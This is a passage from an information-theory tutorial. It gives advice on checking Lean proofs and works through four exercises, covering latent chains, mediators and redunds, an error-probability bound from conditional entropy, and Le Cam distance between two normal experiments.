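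The main risk with a Lean proof is a formal statement that differs from the intended one. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) has a good example in its appendix. Its Lean code sets mutual information to zero whenever the divergence is infinite. This is harmless there because the variables always have finite divergence, but it would be a serious error in a theorem about real-valued latents. Two copies of the same normal variable have infinite mutual information, which the code would set to zero, so a constant would count as an exact natural latent.

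Before trusting a Lean proof, one should read every definition that its final statement uses, then check that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and assumes only the standard axioms.

### Four exercises

**Exercise 1.** Four latents form a chain in which each nearly determines the next, with H(Λ₂|Λ₁), H(Λ₃|Λ₂) and H(Λ₄|Λ₃) all at most ε. What is the smallest k for which H(Λ₄|Λ₁) ≤ kε always holds?

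*Solution.* Adding variables cannot lower entropy, so

H(Λ₄|Λ₁) ≤ H(Λ₂,Λ₃,Λ₄|Λ₁) ≤ H(Λ₂|Λ₁) + H(Λ₃|Λ₂) + H(Λ₄|Λ₃) ≤ 3ε.

The second step uses the chain rule and then drops some conditions. Equality holds, for example, when Λ₁ is constant and each later latent consists of the previous one and a new fair bit. Each step then has an error of 1 bit and the total is 3 bits, so k = 3.

**Exercise 2.** Two latents are each exact mediators between X₁ and X₂. Must the pair also mediate, at least approximately? What if the second latent is an approximate redund instead?

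*Solution.* Two variables can each be a perfect mediator while the pair fails completely. Let X₁, X₂ and A be independent fair bits, and let B be 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. X₁ and X₂ are independent given A, and given B. But A and B together determine whether X₁ and X₂ are equal, so the mediation error of the pair is 1 bit.

A redund Λ′ does limited damage. By the chain rule,

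I(X₁;X₂|Λ,Λ′) ≤ I(X₁,Λ′;X₂|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁).

The same holds with X₁ and X₂ swapped, so the mediation error rises by at most the smaller of the two redundancy errors. You can confirm this inequality with a prover and check the counterexample with dit.

**Exercise 3.** If Y takes finitely many values, the best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most H(Y|X), measured in bits. Show that this probability is also at most H(Y|X)/2.

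*Solution.* Fix a value of X and let m be the largest probability of any value of Y. We need H ≥ 2(1 − m).

If m ≥ ½, merging all the other values into one cannot raise entropy, so H ≥ h(m). The curve h is concave and equals 1 at ½ and 0 at 1, so it lies above the line 2(1 − m) between those points.

If m < ½, every value has probability at most m, so H ≥ log₂ 1/m. This bound and 2(1 − m) both equal 1 at m = ½, and the bound rises faster as m falls.

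Averaging over X finishes the proof. Equality holds when X either reveals a fair bit Y or is blank. For Carol's coin, the upper bound on the probability of wrongly guessing the median from the bias falls from 4.1% to about 2.1%, and the true probability is 1.3%. The inequality involves the probability of an error as well as entropies, so it can't be expressed in provers like ITIP.

**Exercise 4.** Two laboratories each make n independent measurements of θ. The measurements are normal with mean θ and known standard deviation, which is 1 in the first laboratory and 1.001 in the second. What bound can you put on the Le Cam distance between the two experiments? Does the distance grow with n?

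Two facts from Mariucci give a quick bound. The Le Cam distance is at most the largest total variation distance over θ, and the squared Hellinger distance for n independent observations is at most the sum of the squared distances for the individual observations. Each measurement adds about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to that sum, so the Le Cam distance is at most about √(5 × 10⁻⁷·n). This bound is about 0.022 for a thousand measurements, but about 1 for two million, which is too large to be useful.

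Sufficiency gives a far better answer. Each sample is equivalent to its average, which has standard deviation 1/√n for the first sample and 1.001/√n for the second. Adding a little noise to the first average reproduces the distribution of the second exactly. In the other direction, the second average can stand in for the first unchanged. The error is then the total variation distance between two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by 0.1%, which is about 0.0005 for every n.

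The first bound grows because one can tell which laboratory produced a large sample from the scatter of its measurements. This scatter contains no information about θ.
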